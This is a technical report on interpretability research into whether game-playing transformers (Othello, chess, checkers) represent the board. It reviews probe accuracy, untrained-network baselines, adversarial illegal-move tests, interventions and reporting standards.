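| The model's own preferred move | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| The move the model considers least likely | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
| The move that most increases the board probe's error | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most probable | 97.2 | 38 to 39 | 86.4 |

On ordinary test games, both models predict legal moves more than 99.8% of the time. The model trained on human games seems fairly robust to attacks unless the games start with random openings, which lead to unfamiliar positions. The strongest attack on the model trained on random games forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false prediction that the game had ended in 50.2%. Both outcomes break the rules and count as successful attacks, but a false ending is weak evidence about whether the model represents where the pieces are.

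Linear probes on the last layer classified 95.5% of squares correctly in the model trained on random games and 97.0% in the one trained on human games. Balogh and Jelasity also trained versions of both models together with a probe, which raised the probe's accuracy to 100.0%. The strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games for the random-game model and about 35% for the human-game model, so perfect probe accuracy came with hardly any improvement in soundness.

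Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by the probe has little causal effect on the predicted moves. Attacks on the probe were among the weakest. When they succeeded, the illegal move would have been legal on the probe's board in only 14% of cases for the model trained on random games and 19% for the other model. (The paper's main text describes this ratio the other way round, but its argument works only with this reading.) So when the model's move was wrong, the probe was usually right about the squares that mattered. They also calculated the change to the last layer's activations that would improve the probe and the change that would improve the next prediction. The two changes were almost perpendicular in all 24 models.

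This evidence is weaker than evidence from an intervention, because Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the activations. They also probed only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. In Karvonen's chess models, board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and around layer 12 of 16. An attack on the probe can also succeed by making it misread pieces that don't affect the next move, and that misreading would not make the move illegal.

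A network can make an illegal move even when a probe reads its board state accurately, for several reasons. It may misplace a piece in that position, even though the probe is accurate on average. It may represent the board correctly but apply the rules badly, or choose its move by a shortcut that doesn't use its board representation. Moving a piece from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece clearly indicates that the network represented the board incorrectly, but the strongest attack more often produced errors that can come from misapplied rules, such as moving a piece that is blocked.

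Interventions could separate these explanations. Researchers could take the positions where an attack succeeded and read the board from the middle layers. If a piece is misplaced, they could correct it with an edit and see whether the illegal move disappears. If the board is right, they could delete or move a relevant piece and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't change, that would suggest a shortcut. If it changes but is still illegal, that would suggest a fault in how the network applies the rules.

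## What do studies of game-playing models report, and what should they report?

None of the main probing studies of game-playing networks makes all the comparisons described so far. This report has already introduced four of them: the original Othello-GPT paper by Li and colleagues, the follow-up by Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen's chess study, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* by Yuan and Søgaard. Three others extend the experiment. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) trains smaller versions of Othello-GPT, *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) moves to checkers, and *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trains single networks on two versions of Othello at once.

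In the table, "not reported" refers to a paper's full text with its appendices, and "not in main results" only to its main results.

| Study | Majority class | Untrained network | Input floor | Control task | Several seeds | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not in main results | Not in main results | 100 repeats, perhaps of the probe only | Yes |
| Nanda and colleagues | By square and move number | Yes, but implausibly low | The same guess | Not in main results | Not in main results | Yes |
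| Hazineh and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Karvonen | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Joshi and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Yuan and Søgaard | Not reported | Quoted from Li and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
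| Chawla and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Only for which game is being played | Not reported | One seed | Yes |

Only Li and colleagues and Karvonen combine a usable untrained-network baseline with an intervention. The missing control tasks matter little, because the standard designs are poorly suited to board states. It matters more that, apart from the guess by square and move number, no study in the table reports an input floor, meaning how much of the board could be predicted from simple features of the moves.

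### Smaller Othello networks

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads on more than 20 million simulated games. Even the network with one layer and one head predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time. Linear probes on their eight-layer network reached at most 75.8% accuracy with absolute labels and 99.5% with relative labels, which independently confirms the gap that Nanda and colleagues found.

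With relative labels, Hazineh and colleagues' probe was already 90.8% accurate after the first layer, and the first layers of their smaller networks gave similar results. That is about 10 points above the accuracy possible from knowing only who placed each disc, so a single trained layer seems to capture some of the flips. An untrained layer would probably do worse, but they didn't test one.

Their intervention started from a position with two possible next moves. They ran the network on the game that continued with one move, then edited the activations at a single layer so that the probe's output matched the board the other move would have produced. If the network uses that board, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the other move. They measured the resemblance with cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games, and compared it with the resemblance before the edit. Edits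 worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes there were at or near their most accurate.

Edits to the one-layer networks also failed, but this doesn't establish Hazineh and colleagues' conclusion that these networks encode the board without using it. If the edit changes the layer's output, as their description implies, there is no later layer to turn the edited board into moves. The layer's own feed-forward network may have used the board before the edit.

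In Karvonen's single-layer edits of an eight-layer chess network, after a piece was deleted at layer 5, 85.5% of sampled moves were legal on the edited board. The same edit at layer 8 achieved 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without any edit. The final-layer edit fails even though the network clearly uses its board representation, so a failed edit is informative only if enough layers come after it.

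### Checkers

Joshi and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in written records of checkers games. They used 22,607 games between people and, separately, 16 million games of random legal moves. Linear probes labelled each of the 32 playable squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the highest probe accuracy in any layer, and the last column is calculated from these figures.

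| Network | Trained | Untrained | Share of errors removed by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, human games | 86.6% | 75.7% | 45% |
| 8 layers, random games | 87.2% | 75.7% | 47% |
| 4 layers, human games | 80.0% | 76.1% | 16% |
| 2 layers, human games | 79.2% | 76.4% | 12% |
| 1 layer, human games | 72.6% | 76.1% | −15% |

The probe on the one-layer network was less accurate after training, at 72.6%, than before. Without the untrained comparison, a reader might take 72.6% as evidence that the network weakly represents the board. This network never learned to write a complete legal game. It may have learned to keep mainly the most recent characters, which help to predict the next one, and to discard older moves that an untrained network preserves.

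The probe was most accurate on the network trained on random games. Yet that network produced only on the order of 100 legal moves in a test of 100 generated games, compared with 4,808 for the eight-layer network trained on human games. The test stops counting at the first invalid character, so it may understate how well the network has learned the rules. Even so, high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee legal play.

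As in chess, every game starts from the same position, so much of the untrained networks' 76% could come from pieces that haven't moved yet. Joshi and colleagues point out that they ran no interventions, and they call their result a "hint" of a world model, which is about as strong a claim as their evidence supports.

### What "unsupervised grounding" measures

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, BART and Mistral, and report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". This sounds like a probe score, but their method uses no board labels and never checks whether a square is correct. It compares two models with each other:

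1. Both models read Othello games, and the researchers collect the vectors from each model's final layer.
2. They train a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's without being told which vectors belong to the same position. A second network tries to tell mapped vectors from real ones, and the map learns to fool it.
3. They pair up vectors that now lie close together and refine the map with Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best superimposes one set of vectors on another.
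4. The score is the average cosine similarity of the aligned vectors.

The scores in the paper's results range from 72.6% to 97.2%, all below the 99% in its abstract. BART and Mistral got the highest score, on synthetic games, but they scored only 79.1% when the researchers instead fitted the map to known pairs from 1,000 games. The method without known pairs scored higher in 5 of 14 comparisons, although it has less information, so the score seems to depend heavily on how the map is fitted.

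Two models' vectors can also be highly similar without either model representing the board. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games. With that many synthetic games for training, BART's top prediction was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%. Both models receive the same moves, so their vectors could match just by encoding the move number and which squares players have used.

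Two comparisons would test this: the similarity between two untrained networks, and the similarity that alignment produces from random vectors. Yuan and Søgaard report neither. When Chawla and colleagues aligned two sets of probe directions, shuffled versions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring 192 unrelated vectors fairly close together. The figure depends on the number of vectors and dimensions, so it can't serve as a baseline for the language models, but it shows that the similarity produced by chance can be far above zero.

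The results suggest that different architectures learn similar internal vectors for the same games. This is weaker evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provide, because the similarity score is calculated without using the board state, though Yuan and Søgaard regard it as stronger.

### Several rule sets in one network

In *MetaOthello*, the same list of moves can produce different boards under different rules. One variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed row. A move that encloses one or two discs in a row has the same result as in standard Othello, but if it encloses three, the middle one keeps its colour. Chawla and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on equal numbers of games from two variants without labelling which variant each game came from.

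Average accuracy is much less informative here because the standard and NoMidFlip boards differ only where someone has enclosed a longer row. If a network tracks only the standard board, a probe for the NoMidFlip board could output the standard board and still be right on most squares. To show that the network represents both boards, a probe has to succeed on the squares where they differ, using move lists that are legal in both games. Copying the standard board is always wrong on those squares. Chawla and colleagues tested their NoMidFlip probes this way and found that accuracy was highest in layer 5 and fell as the game went on.

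A second variant, DelFlank, removes enclosed discs from the board and lets players place a disc next to any of their own. The stricter test changed the conclusion for this variant. Probes read the DelFlank board accurately in ordinary DelFlank games, but on move lists that are legal in both DelFlank and standard Othello, their accuracy in layer 5 was only about 67%, compared with about 99% for probes of the standard board. Tracking both boards would have helped the network little, because a long list that fits both games almost certainly comes from standard Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello at move 10.

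Interventions then showed that the two games share much of their representation. Editing the model's representation of one game's board with probe directions from the other game worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, and far better than no edit. Accurate probes for both games are therefore not evidence that the model has a separate world model for each.

The paper gives an input baseline only for the probes that identify which game the moves come from. A linear probe on the raw moves and their move numbers did as well as probes on layers 1 to 4. From layer 5 onwards, the probes on the network beat the baseline, estimating the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy. Adding a "NoMidFlip" direction at layer 5 also shifted the predicted moves towards that game, while adding it at earlier or later layers did little. The baseline comparison and the intervention both support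 a role for layer 5, which is more convincing than either result alone. A matching baseline for the board probes would have shown how much of each board the network had to compute. Each network was trained only once, so it's unclear whether layer 5 would play the same role in another training run.

### How scoring changes the result

The Othello studies usually report a probe's accuracy averaged over all 64 squares. The table converts four of these averages into two stricter scores. The first is accuracy on squares with discs, calculated as if 47% of squares are empty and the probe labels all of them correctly. If the probe mislabels some empty squares, its true accuracy on discs is higher. The second is the share of boards the probe gets entirely right, which equals the average accuracy raised to the power of 64 if errors are independent.

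| Probe on Othello-GPT | All squares | Discs only, at least | Whole board, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear, absolute | 73.3% | 50% | 0% |
| Trained, linear, absolute | 79.6% | 62% | 0% |
| Trained, nonlinear, absolute | 98.3% | 97% | 33% |
| Trained, linear, relative | 99.6% | 99% | 77% |

An accuracy of 98.3% sounds nearly perfect but means 1.09 wrong squares per board on average:

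$$0.983^{64} \approx 0.33$$

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one missed move can leave a whole row of discs with the wrong colour. If errors cluster on a few boards, more than a third of the boards will be perfect. An average accuracy of 98.3% is compatible with any share of perfect boards from 0% to 98.3%. At 99.6% accuracy there are 0.26 errors per board on average, so at least 74% of boards must be perfect however the errors are distributed. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by counting perfect boards directly.

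The whole-board score can also be too strict, because a network might find the legal moves without representing every square correctly. Nanda and colleagues noted this when they compared how early the network represents the board and the legal moves. They required all 64 squares to be right, but looser criteria gave similar trends.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe detects rare events. After a move that flips two discs, a probe that always answers "not flipped" is right on 62 of 64 squares, or 97%. Nanda and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for flipped discs, on which such a probe would get 0. Their best linear probe had an F1 score of 97.1%.

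Always answering "yes" can earn a high F1 score when a property is common. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores for many chess properties on a trained network and on a random one of the same design.

| Property | Linear probe, trained | Linear probe, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
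| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Always answering "yes" would match the untrained network's score for the queen if players still had one in 74% of positions. The trained network's 0.67 for pins is therefore better evidence of a learned representation than its perfect score for castling, which partly depends on the move number. The result for checks needs a different baseline because the game records mark a check with a plus sign. The untrained network scored 0 and the trained network scored perfectly, but a program that looked for the sign before the player's turn would also score perfectly, without any knowledge of the board.

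Karvonen and colleagues also excluded blank squares and pieces still on their starting squares from the score, because the place in the game record predicts these well. They tested this change on the chess network with a linear probe and with a sparse autoencoder trained on the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. The linear probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. The autoencoder's score for reconstructing the board fell from 0.52 to 0.01, so nearly all of its apparent success came from the excluded squares.

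With this stricter scoring, a linear probe for the pieces scores 0.98 on the trained network and 0.26 on the untrained one. In Karvonen's earlier study, which counted every square, the untrained networks scored between 0.47 and 0.68, depending on the piece. The studies average their scores differently, but the untrained network's lower score suggests that unmoved pieces explain much of the earlier result. The trained network's score hardly changes, so the new scores are stronger evidence that the network learned to represent the board than the original accuracies of 99% and 75% were.

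In checkers, half of the 64 squares are never used. If Joshi and colleagues had counted them, probe accuracy would have risen from 86.6% to 93.3% for their best network trained on human games and from 75.7% to 87.9% for the untrained one, halving the gap in percentage points. The probe on the trained network would still have made 45% fewer errors than the probe on the untrained one, because adding squares that neither probe gets wrong doesn't change the number of errors.

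### Two results against four baselines

The share of errors removed, written $R$ below, is also useful for comparing one result with several baselines. The table gives $R$ for the best linear probe (20.4% error) and the best nonlinear probe (1.7% error) that Li and colleagues fitted to the synthetic-game network with absolute labels. For the placement baseline, the table uses the unrounded error rate of 19.6% implied by Garg's results.

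| Baseline | Baseline error | $R$, linear | $R$, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 53% | 62% | 97% |
| Most common label by square and move number | 38.2% | 47% | 96% |
| Untrained network, same layer | 27.6% or 26.2% | 26% | 94% |
| Who placed each disc | 19.6% | −4% | 91% |

The choice of baseline barely affects the nonlinear result, because even the strongest of the four baselines makes more than ten times as many errors as the nonlinear probe. The linear result can look like a large improvement or none at all, depending on which baseline a paper uses.

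The 24% and 93% in the earlier comparison come from using each network's best layer instead of the same layer in both. Either choice is reasonable if researchers make it in advance, but comparing the trained network's best layer with the untrained network's worst layer is not.

$R$ can exaggerate differences between accurate probes. Raising accuracy from 99.0% to 99.5% removes half of the errors but corrects only one square in every three boards. Papers should give both error rates alongside $R$.

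### Matching the comparison to the claim

A useful reporting standard would start from what a paper claims and ask for the comparison that could prove the claim wrong.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the game | The most common label for each square and move number |
| The board is easy to read out | The same type of probe on the raw moves |
| Training made the board readable | The same probe on several untrained networks |
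| The network tracks flips | A record of who placed each disc, or test positions where this record gives the wrong colour |
| The network represents complete positions | The share of boards with every square right |
| The network tracks two rule sets | Accuracy on the squares where the two boards differ |
| The network estimates a hidden variable such as skill | A floor from surface cues and a range for the ceiling |
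| The network uses the board | An edit of the board, compared with no edit and with an equally large random edit |

A paper that uses a nonlinear probe to claim that the board is easy to read out should also show how much the probe can learn by itself, for example by measuring description length.

These comparisons are fair only if researchers tune both probes with equal care. Activations from trained and untrained networks can differ greatly in size, so a learning rate that works for one network may leave the other's probe undertrained. Researchers should try the same range of settings for each network, use the same games for both probes, and choose the settings and the layer on validation games that they don't use for the final score. Comparing each probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label is a simple check on the fit, and would have flagged the unexplained scores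 that Nanda and colleagues list for their untrained network.

The same rule applies to interventions. Karvonen tried several strengths, layers and types of edit and reports the best result for each network. This selection can't explain a gap of about 50 percentage points over no edit on 5,000 test positions, but it could matter for smaller effects. Choosing the settings on separate positions would avoid the problem.

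Confidence intervals should treat the game as the unit, not the square. A thousand games with 59 moves each provide nearly 3.8 million labelled squares. If all of these were independent, the standard error of a 98.3% accuracy would be less than 0.01 percentage points. But squares in the same game share most of their history. If accuracy varies between games with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error is

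$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.03$$

percentage points, almost five times as large. Researchers can estimate the interval by drawing 1,000 games at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap between the two probes on the same draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

Such an interval accounts only for the choice of test games, so papers should also report the spread across trained networks, untrained networks and probe fits. Several small trained networks could show how much results vary between runs, since the edits that Hazineh and colleagues made to a network with four layers and one head worked about as well as those on the full-size one.

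### The case against a single mandatory bar

Journals or reviewers could also require every probing study to pass the same test, for instance that a probe on the trained network makes at most half as many errors as a probe on an untrained one. A common threshold would make papers easier to compare and stop researchers from leaving out an inconvenient baseline. Gaps in current practice show that such omissions are a real concern.

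Any threshold for how much training must reduce a probe's errors means different things in different games. In the version of Othello where a disc's square determines its colour, the probe makes no errors even before the network is trained, so a network could miss the threshold while representing the board exactly. In chess, a probe's lead over the baseline could depend largely on whether the score includes pieces that haven't moved.

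Comparing a trained network with an untrained one matters more for some claims than for others. The checkers study has no interventions, so this comparison is almost the only evidence for its conclusion about training. Chawla and colleagues changed the network's predicted moves by editing its internal representation of the board. Adding an untrained network would be useful, but it would not change their conclusion that the network uses what the probe reads.

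A fixed threshold would also discourage researchers from reporting low scores. The 67% accuracy on the DelFlank board is one of the most informative results in *MetaOthello* because it shows that the network drops a board it rarely needs. The result for the one-layer checkers network is informative for the same reason.

Some requirements would be impractical for larger models. Few groups could afford to train a large language model several times, and its developer may not have released the initial weights. Researchers can still probe a freshly initialised network of the same design and report that they studied only one trained model.

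For small game-playing networks, two baselines take so little computation that papers should explain leaving them out. One is the accuracy of guessing the most common label for each square and move number, and the other is the accuracy of the same probe on untrained networks. Publishing the test games with the probe's prediction for every square would be even more useful, because other researchers could then calculate a new baseline, exclude unmoved pieces or count the boards with every square correct without retraining the network.
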